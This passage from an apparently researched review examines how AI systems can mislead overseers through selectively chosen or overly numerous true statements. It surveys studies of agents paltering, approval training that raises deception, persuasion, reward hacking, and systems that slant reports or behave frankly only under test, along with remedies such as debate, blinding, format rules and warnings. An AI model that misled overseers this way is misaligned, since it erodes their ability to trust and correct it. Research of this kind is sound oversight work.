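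A model that usually avoids deception may still use a misleading truth if one is available. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment. In another version, the employee wanted to avoid one colleague, and a second colleague asked for a meeting at the only time the first was free. In 8 of 10 runs, the model accepted this meeting and then gave the clash as its reason for turning down the first colleague, as if the meeting couldn't be moved. When the employee had no wish to avoid anyone, agents usually offered to move the meeting. This version had stricter confidentiality instructions than the main experiment, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

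All of this evidence comes from one scenario in which the listeners were other AI agents. It shows that models sometimes mislead with true statements without being told to, but not how often they do so in other scenarios or whether people would believe them.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback, adjusting them towards answers that evaluators rate highly. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compared two small Llama models before and after such training. The models acted as shop assistants who knew more about the products than the customer did.

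After the training, more than 80% of answers got the top rating for satisfaction, and paltering rose by 57.8%. In another of the researchers' tests, an adviser palters by saying that a fund has historically shown strong returns and leaving out its high risks. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of what customers chose. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, which made it the most harmful of the four kinds they measured, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after.

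This supports the third premise, but it doesn't isolate true statements, because outright falsehoods rose as well. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one of the models implied or claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. A model penalised only for false claims could still earn high ratings by paltering, but the study did not test such a penalty.

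Liang and colleagues say they measured harm by the decisions evaluators made after the conversation, but it is also unclear whether those evaluators were real people or simulated shoppers. Paltering increased much less on their other tests, by 7.9% across a wide range of assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions.

### Many facts, chosen for their effect

If true statements persuade partly by their number, an AI system that says nothing false can still persuade people strongly by telling them many true things. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective strategy was to supply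 facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Strategies that produced more checkable claims per conversation tended to be more persuasive (a correlation of 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The correlation is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from 0.05 to 0.99, and the strategies also differed in ways other than the number of claims.

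Some of the claims were also false, and the prompts and training that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate. We therefore can't assume that a truthful system would persuade as well by adding more facts. With the truth instruction, GPT-4o in the conspiracy study made about as many checkable claims per chat as without it (12.0 compared with 12.6), but was much less successful at promoting the theories. When the conclusion is false, mostly accurate claims seem to be less persuasive than a similar number of partly invented ones.

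Hackenburg and colleagues also provide evidence on the second premise, that a system can predict what will persuade people. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models, but only about 0.6 points on average to models that their developers had already trained extensively.

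Information about the individual made the AI less than one point more persuasive, however the researchers used it. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Both effects were modest, but they were measured in conversations of about nine minutes with strangers. A system that reports to the same overseer for months could learn much more about what that person approves.

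### Whether people notice

An overseer who could recognise a misleading report would have some protection. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong. The language models were allowed to lie.

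When advisers argued for wrong answers, they rarely relied on the truth alone. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones. We can infer little from this about what a truth-bound adviser could achieve, because an adviser who is free to lie has no need to stick to true statements. It does mean most of what we know about persuasive AI comes from systems that used falsehoods.

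The figure is also uncertain because people disagree about what counts as misleading. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement about misleading statements was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for every other category. In Liang and colleagues' studies, people who looked for paltering and similar language agreed even less, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a comparable scale. An overseer can check a false statement against the facts, but readers may disagree about whether a true one is misleading.

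People might instead learn from experience which adviser to trust. In one experiment, participants met an adviser that had been right on four earlier questions or one that had been wrong on all four. Those who learned the correct answer after each question adopted the reliable adviser's final answer 95% of the time and the unreliable one's 61% of the time. A separate group that got no feedback adopted the two advisers' final answers 90% and 89% of the time, respectively, even though they rated the reliable adviser as less often wrong.

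A third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that each participant had answered correctly and confidently, on which the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, participants gave in to a previously reliable adviser 67% of the time and to an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they gave in 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

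An overseer who checks whether each statement in a report is true will find that a system that says only true things has a perfect record, even if its reports mislead. Feedback helps only if it shows whether the approved work turned out well, and such feedback may come late or never. A good record can also make a later mistake more harmful. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been right four times gave 24 participants wrong advice on the last question, and 96% of them accepted it.

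### The case for optimism

On the optimistic view, true evidence mostly supports true conclusions, so a system that can't invent evidence can find more of it when arguing for something true than for something false. The conspiracy study fits this view well. With the truth instruction, GPT-4o lowered belief in the mostly false theories by 11.0 points when it argued against them and raised it by only 4.55 points when it argued for them.

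If a truthful AI system argued for the false side as often as the true one, it would move beliefs about 3.2 points towards the truth on average. A system allowed to invent evidence would move them only 0.5 points. The truthful system would have to argue for the false side about 71% of the time before it did more harm than good. Even if it always argued for the side it was given, and so raised belief by 7.8 points, that threshold would be 58%.

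Other results point the same way:

- Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more large changes of mind. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, and 7% did when it argued for one.
- People were more careful about what they would say in public. In a later study with four newer models, chats against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Chats in favour raised that share by at most 8.8 points.
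- Corrections worked. After the standard GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second chat that rebutted its false claims left belief 3.2 points lower than at the start.
- One of the newer models, GPT-5.2, mostly would not promote conspiracy theories, even with permission to invent evidence. It argued against them in 62.5% of the chats where it had instructions to argue for them, and belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average.

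Jones and colleagues found a similar advantage for truth among people who already had firm views. When a participant was 90% confident, language models were about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when they argued for the right answer. The advantage seems to depend on conversation, since it did not appear when the adviser only named an answer. Someone who can question a system may therefore be safer in this respect than someone who only reads its reports.

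This is a strong case for preferring truthful systems to untruthful ones. It is a weaker answer to the oversight argument, because an overseer's position differs from that of the people in these studies. Conspiracy theories are a favourable test for truth because published evidence against them is plentiful, and a language model's training data will include much of it. An overseer reading a system's report on its own work may have no other source for the facts that count against approval.

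The advantage that Jones and colleagues found shrank to only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident. Overseers will often be unsure about the work of a system more capable than they are.

Corrections would also be harder. The second chat worked by rebutting false claims, and a truthful report contains none. To correct it, someone would have to know and supply the facts it left out.

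Finally, some of the protection came from models that did not pursue the goal they were given. GPT-5.2 mostly told the truth even though it had permission to lie, and GPT-4o sometimes changed sides. The third premise was therefore partly false for these models, and their behavior doesn't show that a ban on false statements would restrain a system that did pursue approval. The other three models in the same study mostly followed their instructions, and they raised belief by 16 to 23 points while inventing much of their evidence.

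### Trained overseers and more capable systems

None of these experiments tested how trained overseers respond to a much more capable system that makes only true statements. The participants were mainly members of the public and students, with little at stake, and the listeners in *Trilemma* weren't people.

Trained overseers could be harder to mislead. In the conspiracy studies, frequent users of AI resisted persuasion more, as did people with more education, though the effect of education was small. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at resisting the advisers, while people who tended to enjoy effortful thinking were. Few of those participants were experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Judges and doctors, who are experts, have been swayed by numbers and wording in their own fields.

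Researchers could settle this by asking experienced overseers to approve or reject work whose quality the researchers already know. One group would decide without a report, a second would get a neutral report, and a third would get a report from a system that is rewarded for approval but can state only facts the researchers have checked. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the slant worsens decisions. The first group is needed because a slanted report can still leave an overseer better off than no report.

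## What protects a decision maker against selective or excessive truth?

An overseer can rarely tell from a report alone what it leaves out, so most remedies add something from outside the report, such as an opponent, a person who filters the evidence, a required format, a warning or a rule about honesty. These remedies address different failures, and a sender who knows which one is in use can get around some more easily than others.

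### An opponent who supplies the missing facts

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Each debater gains by pointing out what the other left out.

Suppose the seller of a bad project runs the lenient test three times, gets one "high" and two "lows", and shows the investor only the "high". An opponent who has the records can show the investor a "low", which proves that the project is bad because a good project never gets one. The investor no longer has to guess how the seller chose the result.

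Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which many of the judges' errors with a single human adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Three studies have compared the two methods using AI advisers and human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology.

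| Study | Correct before or without debate | Correct after debate | Correct before or without a single adviser | Correct after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In all three studies, judges were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. In the third study, the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so its 16-point gain may overstate the benefit.

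A single adviser did the most harm to people who were already right. In the COVID-19 study, when an adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, only 49% of judges still gave that answer at the end.

None of these studies required the debaters to say only true things. The study by Khan and colleagues came closest to testing selective truth, because a tool marked exact quotations from the story as verified. Judges could trust the quotations, but the debaters still chose which passages to quote.

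Opponents do less to protect judges from how an argument is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters to keep to the facts of a detective story. Persuasive techniques such as jargon and extra length still moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

### When the opponent can't help

An opponent can mention a missing fact only if they know it and see why it matters. Suppose each opponent misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. Two opponents who make independent mistakes will both miss it 9% of the time, but two copies of one model may miss it in the same cases, so both would miss it 30% of the time. In the second and third studies, the debaters on both sides were copies of the same model.

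Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when AI models acted as judges. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%, on panels of seven copies of one model, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels that mixed models. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the different models may not have been the only cause.

Debate can also help with excessive information, because the judge may need to check only the point in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater says a function gives the wrong result, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a software library is in use, which a human can check without reading the whole change.

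But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many claims that are too hard to check. Both debaters may know there is a flaw somewhere, yet the honest one can't find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in earlier experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which a prover breaks an argument into smaller claims and an estimator gives each claim a probability. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither debater can find an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

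However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, that falls to about 37%. The prover needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, and for some true conclusions it may not be able to find one.

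### Debaters who learn to win

A sender who adapts to debate may become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Each adviser wrote several arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Selecting arguments this way made judges more accurate when two advisers debated and less accurate when there was only one adviser.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to a weaker AI judge's verdict rather than the correct answer. Without an opponent, the model learned to get approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When an opponent criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the opponent, 72.6%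 without it, and 77.3% when the reward depended on the correct answer.

This is encouraging, but mathematics problems have definite answers, and the judge was not a person. The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given gap, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

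### Controlling what people see and when

An opponent can add missing information, but some facts do harm even when nothing is missing. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

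Blinding the examiner to such facts can prevent this. For facts that the examiner needs, some laboratories use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first records what the print from the crime scene shows, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the first analysis but has to document the change.

This procedure guards against circular reasoning, in which an examiner sees a feature in the suspect's print and then finds it in the blurred print from the crime scene. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because an official review found circular reasoning in that case.

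The evidence for the bias is better than the evidence for the remedy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a study of firearms examiners who checked a colleague's conclusion in real cases. Their odds of disagreeing were five times higher when they didn't know the colleague's conclusion. This suggests that checks are much less independent when the second examiner knows the first one's answer, but it doesn't show how often either examiner was wrong.

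Delaying an irrelevant fact may not protect a decision maker from its influence. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, mostly without relevant experience, to judge the risk that an offender would commit another crime. Everyone used a standard scale, which gave a below-average risk. One group saw only the facts that the scale required. A second group also saw irrelevant facts before using the scale, and a third saw them afterwards. The irrelevant facts moved people's final judgments away from the scale's result, and seeing them later did not reduce the effect.

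Critics objected that sequential unmasking requires leaving irrelevant facts out altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that this is difficult in forensic psychology, where experts have little guidance on which facts are relevant. They also accept that their experiment tested only one part of the procedure.

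*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes another objection: context can help examiners reach more accurate conclusions. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, Thompson uses a statistical model to show how context can instead make a court's decisions worse.

Suppose an examiner normally declares a match for 90% of pairs of prints from the same person and 0.1% of pairs from different people. A match then raises the odds that the suspect left the print 900-fold. After hearing about a confession, the examiner accepts weaker similarities, and the rates rise to 95% and 1%. A match now raises the odds only 95-fold, but the jury still hears "match". The jury may also count the confession twice, once directly and once through its effect on the examiner.

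Blinding works well against a persuasive sender, who can't influence people with facts they never see. But someone else has to decide what is relevant. If an AI system prepares the file on its own work, it has the same freedom to select facts as when it writes the report. Overseers could still inspect a sample of the work and record a first judgment before they read the system's account of it.

A computer can also learn when to withhold information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, compare how often people make mistakes with and without a piece of information, such as a prediction from an AI model. For a case with known features x:

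Value of showing the information = error rate without it for cases like x − error rate with it for cases like x

The best policy shows the information only when this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often the information can be shown, the policy starts with the cases where the value is highest. On benchmark data, a policy that estimated these values from past decisions led to fewer errors than always or never showing the information. In two experiments with people, this policy did better than or about as well as letting participants choose when to see the information.

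This policy depends on past cases with known answers. If the sender changes how it selects or words its reports, those cases become a poor guide to the harm the next report will do.

### Rules about format

A required format can stop a sender from choosing the most persuasive wording or burying the main facts. In the Geneva survey, far fewer doctors preferred the new drug when they read the two death rates than when they read only the relative reduction, which suggests what a rule requiring absolute risks might achieve. The rule would need to specify whether to report deaths or survival, because that choice also changed the doctors' ratings.

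Tables can improve choices as well as impressions. In 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a randomised trial that used advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some participants saw the usual small print, while others saw a one-page table of each drug's benefits and side effects. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the table group chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the small-print group.

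Length limits matter most when senders learn that length persuades. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debater that criticised solutions wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining some points clearly, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

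A sender can move the problem to something the rule doesn't cover, as firms in Persson's model do when they complicate the product itself. A word limit also gives the sender an excuse to leave out unwelcome facts. It is safer to require answers to fixed questions, such as how many tests the system ran and how many failed. These answers are easier to check than the overall impression, but the system may still be able to choose what counts as a test.

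### Warnings about selective information

Warnings are easy to give and don't require anyone to know the missing facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning told people that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political issue with a model that tried to change their view.

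Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the first experiment, on housing, views moved 1.8 points less on a 100-point scale. In the second, on 15 other issues, they moved 3.2 points less with the general warning and 3.5 points less when people were also told which side the model would argue for. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

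The reduction in points is more certain than the percentage. The model nearly always argued against a participant's initial view, and people who give strong answers often give milder ones when asked again. Some of the movement in the unwarned group may therefore not have been caused by persuasion.

General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would also discount accurate and balanced information.

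That matters because a warning that weakens all information equally, like discarding half of it at random, helps only when the information would do more harm than good. Such a warning would have left people worse off with the truthful GPT-4o in the conspiracy study, if the model had argued for each side equally often.

A sender that knows about the warning could try to seem balanced, for example by volunteering a few weak objections to its own case. Neither experiment tested this. Telling people that something may be missing also doesn't tell them how far to correct, although in earlier experiments, prompts to consider the unseen side helped when the correction was easy.

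### Honesty standards that cover impressions

The instruction to GPT-4o covered the accuracy of its arguments. Some developers' standards also cover the impression a statement creates. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly bar its models from misleading users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

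American securities law has a comparable rule against half-truths. A company that makes a statement to investors must include any important fact whose omission would make the statement misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this rule does not cover pure silence. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake is silent if he tells his parents nothing about it, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

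A seller who reports a project's one "high" test result and omits two "low" ones is like the second child. An AI system that reports nothing about its tests is more like the first, so a rule against half-truths may need to be paired with a duty to report.

Investors who sue under the securities rule generally have to show that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove intent. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression on reasonable consumers. The consumer standard fits AI systems better because it is hard to establish what a model intended.

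It is also hard to establish that a report is misleading. An auditor needs to know which facts the system had, which it left out, and what a reader would conclude from the rest. In the studies described earlier, even people who looked for misleading language often disagreed about whether a true statement was misleading.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, says the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Among other things, the tests it describes check whether the model invents facts, accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. These failures are easier to score than a misleading selection of true facts.

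A slant may also be visible only across many reports. In *JANUS*, models with a goal put the favourable fact first about 11 percentage points more often. Suppose an auditor checks one pair of facts in each report and knows that a neutral system would put the favourable one first half the time. The auditor would need about 160 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 61%.

In a securities case, investors can often obtain internal documents and compare them with what the company told the public. Auditors of AI systems could make a similar comparison if they had complete records of what the system read, tried and found. They could also give the system test cases where they know all the facts, and change only what it stands to gain from approval. But a system that recognises these tests could report frankly in them and still slant its reports elsewhere.
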